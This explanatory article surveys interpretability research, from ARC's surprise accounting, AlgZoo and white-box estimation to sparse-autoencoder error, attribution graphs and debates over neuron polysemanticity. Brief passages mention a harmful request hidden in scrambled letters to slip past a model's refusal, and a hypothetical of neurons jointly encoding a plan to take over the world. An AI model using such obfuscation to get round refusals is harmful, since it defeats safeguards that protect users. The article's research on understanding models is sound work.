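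The trouble came from what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. A trained network's weights only approximately match the simple account, and the deviations have no pattern that a prover could describe briefly. Suppose there are 100 deviations, and each moves an output up or down by 0.01. If the directions are effectively random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 0.1. A prover who has not examined them individually cannot assume they cancel and must allow for a total of 1. If the right answer leads the runner-up by 0.5, the network is almost always correct but the proof fails. Later layers can multiply the bound, so it grows quickly with depth.

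A prover can always examine the deviations one by one, which makes the proof longer, or assume the worst, which weakens the guarantee. The method therefore penalizes the unexplained part, unlike any of the earlier measures. But I think the penalty is too large, because most people would accept that a hundred tiny, patternless errors will probably not all point the same way.

### Surprise accounting

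The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, makes the more relaxed assumption, treating unexplained quantities as random until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. Its researchers then measure how surprising the network's performance still is in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. The total surprise is the size of the explanation in bits plus the surprise that remains once we have it.

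Suppose a small network answers 16 yes-or-no questions and gets them all right. With no explanation, that is like calling 16 coin tosses correctly, which counts as 16 bits. Now suppose someone finds a rule that takes 5 bits to specify and determines 12 of the answers. The other four still count as one bit each, so the total is 5 + 4 = 9 bits. A 16-bit rule that determined every answer would not reduce the total at all. A long list of exceptions also makes an explanation less useful, because each exception adds bits to the total.

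According to Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026), we fully understand a network when the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it. Suppose someone generated networks at random and kept the best of 512. That is 9 bits of selection, which equals our 9 bits of surprise, so nothing is left to explain, even though four of the answers follow no rule. If the selection amounted to only 6 bits, it would leave 3 bits of surprise unaccounted for, and we should look for a shorter explanation. A network that memorised an arbitrary table could also count as fully understood, provided training put in as many bits as the table contains.

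Surprise accounting is unusual among the strict measures because it allows an explanation to leave an unexplained remainder, though it still demands more than a high score on test inputs. Its weakness is that nobody can directly measure how many bits of optimisation a real training run supplied. The size of the weights gives an upper limit, but that limit is far too high for a large model.

### Does every striking regularity have a reason?

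Surprise accounting is useful only if there are good explanations to find. ARC believes there are, an idea that comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s rather than 10%, mathematicians would expect somebody to be able to explain it.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. A reversible circuit is made of simple logical operations, and each possible output comes from exactly one input. These are not the circuits studied in interpretability research. A circuit that turns 30 bits into 30 bits has about a million inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its input thoroughly, each of these inputs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output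 that also ends in ten zeros, so we expect about 1,024 such cases. The coincidence is that there are none, which has a probability of around e⁻¹⁰²⁴, effectively zero.

Some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some such reason, and that the reason can be written down briefly. More exactly, the conjecture is that there is a fast checking procedure that takes a circuit and a short piece of advice about it, accepts every circuit with the property when given the right advice, and rejects 99% of random circuits whatever the advice.

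If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would amount to NP = coNP, a statement in complexity theory that most experts believe is false. Because the checker may be wrong about a few random circuits, the advice can be an argument that makes a claim believable without proving it.

Nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture. In early 2025, *A computational no-coincidence principle* described it as something that ARC had formulated in 2023 and had not worked on directly for a while. Since then, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* has shown that, given a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose replacing the logical circuits with random neural networks. They prove that a very wide random network gives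 nearly independent outputs for different inputs exactly when its neurons' response is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The common ReLU response, which is zero for negative inputs, qualifies only if it is shifted downwards.

We can learn little from the lack of a proof, because the Alignment Research Center (ARC) suspects that the conjecture could not be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics even if it is true. One could probably never rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. We would learn more from a refutation, and ARC says it might then stop believing that neural networks are explainable in its sense. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that the group does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding the structure behind a strange behaviour and using it. It adds that continued failure on simple examples would be "a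 huge red flag".

Even if explanations always exist, they could be too hard to find. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who came back to run ARC in 2026, says all computational phenomena very likely have good explanations, mainly because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising result of this kind. But he gives better than even odds that finding explanations for neural networks is much harder than training them. The historical argument seems weaker to me than he suggests, because mathematicians choose many of their problems for being tractable, while training does not select networks for being easy to explain.

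### AlgZoo

ARC released AlgZoo in January 2026 to show how hard this is even for tiny networks. The collection contains models with 8 to 1,408 weights. ARC has spent longest on a family of models that read a list of numbers one at a time and must output the position of the second-largest. To ARC, explaining such a model means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from the weights, instead of extrapolating from its results on examples.

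The smallest model in the family has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It makes about one error in 13,000. The model's decision depends on the sign of a quantity that has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the two inputs and the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ take different values in six regions of the plane. In four regions, it is enough to know which coefficient is larger. In the other two, they have to be almost equal. Hilton, in *AlgZoo*, adds up the surprise like this:

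| What the analyst checks | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the 10 parameters, and whether each of four weights is larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to about 1 part in 2,048 in each of two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Hardly any surprise remains after these checks, because they predict the error rate almost exactly. Training probably had to tune those last two pairs of coefficients, so it plausibly supplied about 40 bits of optimisation. Hilton is therefore fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. But the analysis goes through the regions one at a time, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the network's depth. For a much deeper network, the same approach would need far more bits than the weights contain.

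The next model has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases, and they believe they more or less understand the model. They can also build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

ARC's researchers are stuck on a model with 432 parameters that picks out the second-largest of ten numbers correctly 95.3% of the time. They can describe some of its 16 neurons well. One neuron holds the largest number seen before the latest one, and another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. If the inputs begin 3, 5, 4, these neurons hold 3 and 2 after the second number, and 5 and 0 after the third. A third neuron holds the largest number so far minus the latest one. Two more hold nearly the same difference, except that each ignores one earlier position when taking the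 largest. This is useful because leaving out the largest number reveals the second-largest. ARC used the idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

ARC does not accept this explanation, though it would be good by many standards, because of what it leaves unexplained. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that are hard to describe this way. Nobody has matched most of the trained model's neurons to those of the handmade one. Every description is also approximate, with larger errors for the more complicated neurons. So the researchers know a good way to do the task and part of how this model does it, but they cannot deduce that the model will be right 95.3% of the time.

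ARC's challenge is to estimate that accuracy from the weights as precisely as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. This is easier than fully understanding the model, but sampling is hard to match. Running the model on 10,000 random lists usually gives the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. Volunteers have since figured out more of how the model works. One found that the activations of four neurons closely follow a simple formula involving the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Such patterns come from watching the model run, but the challenge requires deducing the estimate from the weights. No solution appears to have been published.

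ARC has made more progress on untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate the average output of a simple network with random weights without running it on any inputs. They start from the known distribution of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes its mean, its spread and, for more precision, further statistics that describe its shape. For networks whose neurons have polynomial responses, they prove that with a fixed depth and a sufficiently small error, the computation their method needs grows in proportion to the network's width, while the computation needed for sampling grows with the width squared. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method was sometimes over 100 times better than sampling.

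Depth is still a problem. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on the ratio of layers to width, raised to a power that increases with the number of statistics they track. That ratio was 1/64 in their experiments. ARC then sponsored a public contest in which the networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons, a ratio of 1/8. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in the first phase tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers made the networks wider and shallower for the second phase, which brought the ratio back to 1/64 and gave methods like ARC's a better chance.

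An estimate that works for nearly all random networks shows what to expect of a network in which nobody has found any structure. If a trained network performs far better than that, researchers have to explain the difference.

### High scores on networks that learned nothing

The less demanding measures need a similar baseline, and researchers often leave it out. Heap and colleagues supplied one for sparse autoencoders. They copied language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the trained weights in the copies with random ones. They trained autoencoders on the originals and the copies, and scored both sets in the usual ways.

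One common score measures how well people, or more often other AI models, can label the features. Heap and colleagues had a language model write a description of each feature from examples of text that activated it. The model then used the description to judge whether the words marked in new examples were the ones that activated the feature. In many settings, the features of random networks scored about as well as those of trained ones, and several measures of how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt the activations were also similar. The results were most similar for the larger models. In the smallest, random networks scored noticeably lower, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that scores differed between trained and random networks with a single layer.

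The labels had some meaning. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so that the same word was represented differently each time, and the labelling score dropped almost to chance. A random network, by contrast, still responds consistently to a given word. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that is active on one particular word, and a language model can easily label it. The label is accurate, but it describes something that was in the text before any training.

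Heap and colleagues found this difference by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In trained models, the spread increased from the early layers to the later ones, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random networks, features stayed tied to one word or a few. A researcher who reported only the labelling score averaged over many features would have missed this difference, and might have taken the score as evidence of how much of the model's learned computation the autoencoder had captured.

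This objection mostly doesn't apply to loss recovered, because a random network predicts text so badly that there is no performance to recover, whichever activations are used. The other scores mean little unless they are compared with those for a randomised copy of the network. Researchers also need to repeat the comparison for each kind of data. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, where autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones, perhaps because a useful idea such as a knight fork, unlike a rare word, isn't visible in just one part of the input.

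## How much of a language model is still unexplained?

Anthropic's researchers extracted a dictionary of 13 million features from one of their Claude models. Some of the features stood for neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but the dictionary missed smaller places that Claude could answer questions about, such as coffee shops and street intersections. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), Chris Olah estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests that a full dictionary would be at least a hundred times larger. He compared the sparse autoencoder used to extract the features to a telescope that picks up the brightest stars first. Features rarer than some level might never be extracted, and he called these dark matter, in the older sense of matter that we know only by its influence. Each one would be of little importance, because the model seldom uses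 it.

Rare features are probably only part of the problem. Researchers have since measured what autoencoders leave unexplained, and some of it doesn't seem to shrink as dictionaries grow.

### The error of a sparse autoencoder

The reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder is the activations minus the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. If the activations are (3, 4) and the autoencoder returns (3, 3), the error is (0, 1). Researchers usually average the error's squared length over many inputs and divide by the variance of the activations to get the share of variance left unexplained.

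If rare features were the whole trouble, a large enough dictionary would bring this share down to zero. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked at what happens in practice. For layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B, their results fit a curve that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*:

unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of features)^(−0.317)

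By this formula, 16,000 features leave about 31% of the variance unexplained and a million features leave 22%. No matter how many features are used, 18.6% would remain unexplained. Halving the rest of the unexplained variance takes about nine times as many features.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether the error can be predicted from the original activations. They used ready-made autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, focusing mainly on layer 12 of the smaller Gemma and layer 20 of the larger one. Using about 247,000 lists of activations, they fitted a linear rule that predicts each number in the error as a weighted sum of the numbers in the original activations. By their summary, the rule predicts about half of the error and over 90% of its length on activations they had held back. Across all the autoencoders, the results ranged from 15% to 72% for the error and 70%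 to 95% for its squared length.

This is odd, because the autoencoder had the same activations to work from. A plausible reason is that it can use only a few features at a time. If part of every activation is spread thinly over hundreds of directions, describing that part takes many features, but a linear rule can capture it easily. Predicting the error still doesn't explain it, because the rule's output has no labels. Shi and colleagues also caution that the "half" is an average over the separate numbers in the error, so it may not equal half of the error's total variance.

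With the linear rule, Engels and colleagues could divide the error into three parts:

- *Absent features* are the part that disappears as the dictionary grows.
- *Linear error* is what the linear rule can predict but a larger dictionary apparently would not remove.
- *Nonlinear error* is what neither the autoencoder nor the linear rule recovers.

In the two middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew with the number of active features held fixed. All the improvement there came from the other parts of the error. In some other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat. Larger autoencoders also tended to fail on the same fragments of text as smaller ones.

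The nonlinear error affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues put it back into the activations, the predictions improved about as much as its size would suggest. But it was harder to decompose than the linear part. A new autoencoder trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part, and learned features that were about five percentage points less interpretable.

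### Missing work or a limit of the method?

It seems that more work could explain the error caused by missing features, although finding them may take enormous effort. More work also seems able to remove some of the error caused by choosing the wrong features. An autoencoder picks its features in one quick pass, and a slower search through the same dictionary often finds a better combination. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that such a search cut the size of the error by 15 to 25% for small autoencoders with 4,096 features. Engels and colleagues tried a search on the Gemma autoencoders, but it reduced the unexplained variance by only 3 to 5% and barely changed the nonlinear error.

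The nonlinear error looks more like a limit of sparse autoencoders, because neither larger dictionaries nor better searches remove much of it. Other methods might still explain it. Engels and colleagues could predict between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error from the features of earlier components in the network, so looking beyond a single layer helps a little. They also suggest penalties other than sparsity, and autoencoders with a separate channel for the thinly spread part. The 18.6% floor is an extrapolation beyond the largest dictionaries measured, so a team couldn't use it to justify permanently removing anything from the list of unexplained parts.

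### Attribution graphs and error nodes

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network. But to explain an answer, researchers have to follow the computation from the prompt to the output, and gaps in the explanation of one layer affect the explanation of the next.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) does this with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for the layer's computation. In the cross-layer version, each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Ameisen and colleagues built a "replacement model" by swapping the original model's neurons for these features and leaving the attention layers unchanged. With 10 million features, the replacement for a small 18-layer language model chose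 the same next fragment of text as the original on 50% of prompts. The test was fairly hard, since it used only prompts on which the original was right but gave its choice a probability below 80%.

A replacement that disagrees with the original model half the time is a poor guide to it, so Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt they study. They run the original model, record what the features miss at each layer, and add the missing amount back as a constant. If a neuron layer should output 10 and the features supply 8, an *error node* supplies the other 2. They also fix the attention patterns at their original values. The outputs now match exactly, but only because the researchers chose the constants to make them match. An *attribution graph* shows how features and error nodes influence one another and the final answer. Error nodes have arrows leading out but none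 leading in, so nobody can trace where their contributions came from.

On average, 61% of the influence running from the prompt to the output passed only through features, and the rest passed through at least one error node. When each layer had its own transcoder, only 37% avoided error nodes. Some of this improvement may come from shorter paths, which averaged 2.3 steps instead of 3.7 and so had fewer chances to include an error node. A more lenient score, which gives partial credit for each step, was nearly the same for both setups (80% against 78%).

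Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They judged the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and said that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their replacement used 30 million features and had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the best replacement of the small model.

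In one case, Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where Haiku's refusal came from. A user had asked for a program that steals passwords, with much of the request in scrambled letters, and almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. They weren't very surprised, because the transcoder's training data included little text like this. But the gap is still worrying, because attackers choose unusual text on purpose.

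Other gaps produce no error node. Asked when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, Haiku answered B. The graph traced this answer to the letter B in the question, which is correct but doesn't show why Haiku chose B. The model had selected 1945 in its attention layers, which the graph doesn't explain. The scores also don't detect wrong labels. While studying addition, the team first thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, but it detected that the numbers being added ended in 6 and 9. They found the mistake because they could check every two-digit sum. The same check isn't possible for refusals, because nobody can list every request a model might refuse.

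No single figure measures how much of a language model is unexplained. Shi and colleagues point out that shares of variance, shares of influence and shares of satisfying prompts measure different things and can't be converted into one another. The models are also old, since Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet all date from 2024. In Claude 3 Sonnet, autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance in one middle layer.

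### A small remainder with the wrong features

All these figures could improve without anyone understanding the model better, because the features in the dictionary may not be the ones the model computes with. The strong form of the feature hypothesis is that everything a network represents is a sum of separate feature directions, so a complete dictionary would leave nothing out. Lewis Smith argued in 2024 that the evidence supports only the weaker claim that *some* features work this way. One apparent exception is the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a two-dimensional circle. Olah thought interpretability researchers could handle such cases as long as features still add together and grow stronger by scaling up, but would have to start over if they don't.

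Even if Olah is right, a perfect reconstruction doesn't show which features the model uses. Suppose that at some layer the activations always point north but vary in strength. A single feature pointing north reconstructs them exactly. So does a pair of features pointing 60 degrees to the east and west of north, because the sideways parts cancel. Pairs tilted up and down, or at other angles, would also work. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that, when activations vary along one direction like this, infinitely many autoencoders have zero error, and two of them can have dictionaries that are almost perpendicular. Experiments can mislead too. If a researcher silences the eastern feature, the activation swings west, which could look like evidence that the model uses that feature.

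Training can also push an autoencoder towards the wrong description. Shi and colleagues describe work by Chanin and others on a feature in a Gemma model that was active on most words beginning with S, but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" also encoded its first letter. Using one feature instead of two lowers the penalty for activity, and in a simplified case the reconstruction stays exactly the same. The label "begins with S" is then wrong, but the reconstruction error doesn't reveal the mistake.

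Heap and colleagues, discussed in the last section, got high scores from networks with random weights. According to the same survey, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network but restricted what the autoencoder could learn, for example by fixing the dictionary's directions at random. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on a test of how well a language model could describe their features, against 0.90 for normal ones, and did slightly better on a test of editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). A high score on these two tests is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. Learned directions did help in a different test, on the circuit that chooses between "Mary" and "John", where a dictionary with random directions did much worse than trained ones.

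Unexplained variance can also understate what is missing, because a small part of an activation can have most of the effect. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) split a model's representation of a concept into two parts. One part, built from directions that make particular words more likely, held only 6 to 7% of the variance. When they replaced this part with the corresponding part of another concept, the new concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Replacing everything else had that effect in only 5%. Shi and colleagues found no independent replication, and the models are proprietary. If the result holds up, an explanation could cover over 90% of the variance in such a representation and still miss most of what drives the answer.

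Ameisen and colleagues accept that a transcoder could compute its outputs differently from the original model, even with zero error on its training data. They tested for this by making the same change in both models and comparing the effects. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew quickly over further layers. Larger dictionaries, which left less unexplained, did no better on this test and perhaps slightly worse.

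### Taking the weights apart

One response is to decompose the weights instead of the activations, since the weights do the computing. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tried this on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They rewrote each of its 24 main weight matrices as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece measures how far the incoming activations point in one direction and adds a matching amount of another direction to the output. Any part of the weights that the pieces don't account for is again a remainder. The method produced about 10,000 working pieces, and on average 205 of them mattered for any one fragment of text.

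A piece counts as unimportant on an input only if it can be removed along with any selection of the other unimportant pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues explain the rule with an absurd decomposition that has a separate piece for each input in the training data. On each input, the piece invented for it produces the right output, and all the others are declared unimportant. The reconstruction is perfect, but it is only a lookup table, so it reveals nothing about how the model works. The rule excludes this decomposition because the invented pieces would interfere with one another if they were left in.

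The original model has a loss of 2.71. Bushnaq and colleagues also report how far its training had progressed when it was only as good as each reduced version:

| What they keep | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| All the pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| The important pieces, with random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the important pieces (several definitions) | 2.94–3.02 | 8–12% |

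An autoencoder with 16 million features recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. This result is only roughly comparable to that of the weight method, which replaces nearly all of a tiny model.

Removing pieces that the method rates as unimportant can still damage the model. Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimiser to search for the most damaging combination of these removals. Twenty steps of the search changed the model's predictions moderately, and 320 steps ruined them. Some of this damage may be unavoidable, because an adversary can make small random effects add up when they would normally cancel, much as structureless errors spoil compact proofs. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness to demand. They suggest asking which removals a researcher would want to make, and on which inputs. They also say their explanations are incomplete, because their graphs show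 how strongly one piece affects another but not the function that connects them.

Researchers can also start with a network that is easier to analyze, such as a weight-sparse transformer, in which training forces most weights to be exactly zero. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) found that 12 to 31% of the weights in such a model each have a single short description of what the model uses them for. The other 69 to 88% may still be explainable, because they may need several descriptions each or make sense only in combination.

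## Can a component written off as meaningless turn out to have a meaning?

In a 2020 paper on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network built by Google, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues could not make sense of neuron 4e:55. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes their list of what activated it: "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". They saw nothing in common between cats and cars, and the neuron became the standard example of one that responds to an arbitrary mix of things. In October 2026, Cammarata reversed his view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, writing that the images share a V shape and that the field had misread them.

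If he is right, researchers gave up on a component that had an ordinary explanation, then spent years on methods designed for components without one.

### Why nobody kept looking

Superposition, in which features overlap because there are too few neurons to hold them separately, gave people a reason to stop asking why a neuron has its particular meanings. On that theory, a network might pair cats with cars simply because they rarely appear together, and many other pairs would have worked almost as well. Cammarata compares this supposedly arbitrary mix to a knot that researchers had to untie before they could study anything, usually by training a sparse autoencoder and examining that instead of the neurons.

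Early work on language models seemed to confirm this. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had neurons in their small model rated on a 14-point scale. The median neuron scored 0, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. That same year, Cammarata started a project at OpenAI that used GPT-4 to describe the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. The researchers then tested how well a model could predict each neuron's activations from its description. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the project interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons, which Cammarata said was by its most generous measure.

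### The V shape

Cammarata had seen the grid of cat and car images hundreds of times. When he finally asked what single thing they might all show, he answered in about five seconds, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. Pool-table corners and the noses of bullet trains also activate the neuron. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds fox faces and V-shaped flames, and notes that rounded shapes inhibit it. A dobermann's face doesn't activate it.

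The pool table is better evidence than the cats and cars, because the description "a mixture of cats and cars" gives no reason to expect it. Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons like this, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share. Researchers had been describing neurons with lists of nouns, but he now asks how he would describe a neuron to someone without using groups of nouns.

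In a revision on 30 October, he clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. This is a weaker claim than saying the neuron simply detects Vs. A pure V detector should respond to a V cut out of paper about as strongly as to a cat, whereas a neuron for V-shaped cats and cars might hardly respond to the paper V.

### Branches instead of knots

Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to have several meanings got them through what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that already detects one thing starts to respond to something close to it, then to something close to that. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily think the combination was arbitrary.

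Under superposition, a network packs unrelated things together, so a neuron's second meaning could be almost anything that rarely occurs alongside the first. Under recursive generalization, neurons grow by branching, so the second meaning should be closely related to the first, and researchers should be able to watch it appear. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original design, followed the least interpretable neurons he could find, and saw them take on meanings close to those they already had.

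He also trained versions with later improvements to deep networks, without changing the model's size or training data. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the original, but 99 to 100% were in the improved version. The original was therefore hard to interpret partly because its late layers had learned badly, and better observers alone would not have found 99% of those neurons easy to read. When he varied the size by a factor of 300, the smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for all kinds of car, instead of neurons that mixed cars with something else. This is probably his best argument against superposition in these models, since superposition should cause more mixing when there are fewer neurons.

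The 2020 paper also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah thought the network was storing the car where later neurons could find it, but Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. In Dennett's terms, the two had taken out a loan of intelligence by assuming a reader that turned out not to exist.

Sometimes a component seems meaningless only because the observer has missed what its inputs have in common. Cammarata found a neuron in a large language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses containing Base64, a code that turns data into apparently random letters. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found more "pr" words.

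### From 1.7% to 90%

Using current AI tools, Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL and estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Neurons in Qwen3-32B, a newer model from Alibaba, can output positive or negative numbers, and each direction is called a *pole*. He reports that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

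The 90% and the 1.7% from 2023, which news reports often set side by side, are not directly comparable, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything*, partly because they describe different models. Even the 1.7% and the 70%, which describe the same model, measure different things. The 2023 project tested whether a written description could predict a neuron's activations, while the new audit checks whether the neuron has one main theme. A neuron could have an obvious theme and still fail the older test because GPT-4 described it badly, or because the description didn't show how strongly the neuron would respond to each word.

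Counting poles instead of neurons also makes the result look tidier. A neuron that gave positive outputs for cooking and negative ones for tax law would have two unrelated meanings, but it would count as two clean poles. If 90% of poles are clean and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) are clean in both directions.

The figures depend most on what counts as one meaning. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technologies of the period. Cammarata treats these as related offshoots, and says that the share of neurons with one meaning changes with the cut-off for weak activations. *NeuronScope* (2026) breaks each description into separate conditions, groups similar ones, and finds about five meanings per neuron in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. A bigger sample wouldn't settle this, because with 500 neurons, chance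 moves a figure of 70% by only about four points either way, much less than changing the definition does.

Cammarata himself gives little weight to the score. He removed it from a draft, then restored it because early reviewers wanted at least a rough number. He thinks the reason things share a neuron matters more.

### The companion paper

The technical paper that Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), came out on 10 November. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture-of-experts" model in which a router sends each fragment of text to a few of many small sub-networks. For each neuron, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, instead of starting from whether the texts that activate it look alike. They grouped the cases where the neuron does the same job into *modes*. Most neurons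 had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The others had a few, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

They also found that the model relies mostly on strong activations. When they silenced the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts for each fragment of text, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. That increase is modest, but by the scaling rule used earlier for loss recovered, lowering the loss by that much takes about 1.8 times as much computing power.

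This result looks less impressive across other models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 models and counted the neurons each had to keep. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per fragment to about 286,000. Even if each neuron had a plain label, nobody could follow how 286,000 of them together produced one word. Søgaard's film-review classifier had the same problem with its thousands of words, though each was easy to understand. inneratom-ai also notes that Goodfire left one always-active expert untouched. If that expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%.

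Researchers outside Goodfire have found some support for the main claim. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes "John" more likely both when it is active for the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is active for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. These two contexts seem unrelated, and an automated description based on the neuron's inputs didn't mention John.

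### What the critics said

Within days of the essay, MIT Technology Review collected several reactions, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. The first criticism was fair at the time, since Cammarata had called the essay a working hypothesis and the Qwen audit preliminary. Tigges and colleagues have since added experiments to what had been largely one researcher's judgement, but they used a different model and different definitions, so they did not directly confirm the 90% figure.

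Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. He objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata replies that little in interpretability depends on where one draws the line between one meaning and several. That may be true for someone studying how neurons develop, but the distinction matters to someone checking a model for a particular behaviour. The history of the "iy" neuron explains why it responds to "do it yourself", but an auditor who had labelled it "iy" would still be surprised when it fired on a phrase without those letters.

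Nanda also objects that even perfect labels for individual neurons could miss what neurons do in combination. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Studying either neuron alone would not reveal this, and GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups. Cammarata concedes that how much such combinations matter is an open question.

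Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center was blunter, estimating that the field understands under 0.01% of what happens inside the best models, a figure *Media Monitor* also reports. He thinks the essay misleads the public about how far researchers have got. His estimate is compatible with the 90%, because labelling a neuron explains very little about how thousands of them interact. Hilton's group can describe several neurons in its 432-parameter network well, but it can't deduce from the weights how often the network will be right. Cammarata expects the work to get easier, as in a crossword, because each explained neuron narrows down what its neighbours could be doing. He calls the strongest version of this hope highly speculative, and it hasn't come true so far in Hilton's small network.

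Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, also benefits financially if customers believe that neural networks can be interpreted. On the other hand, Cammarata was overturning his own best-known work. The conflict of interest is a reason for people outside Goodfire to check the labels, and inneratom-ai has promised a study that will test the 90% figure.

### Discovery or invention?

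Cammarata writes that polysemanticity is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an Alignment Forum essay, illustrates this with a gauge that rises when a system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix. The gauge measures entropy, but an observer who had never heard of entropy would conclude that it measures two unrelated things.

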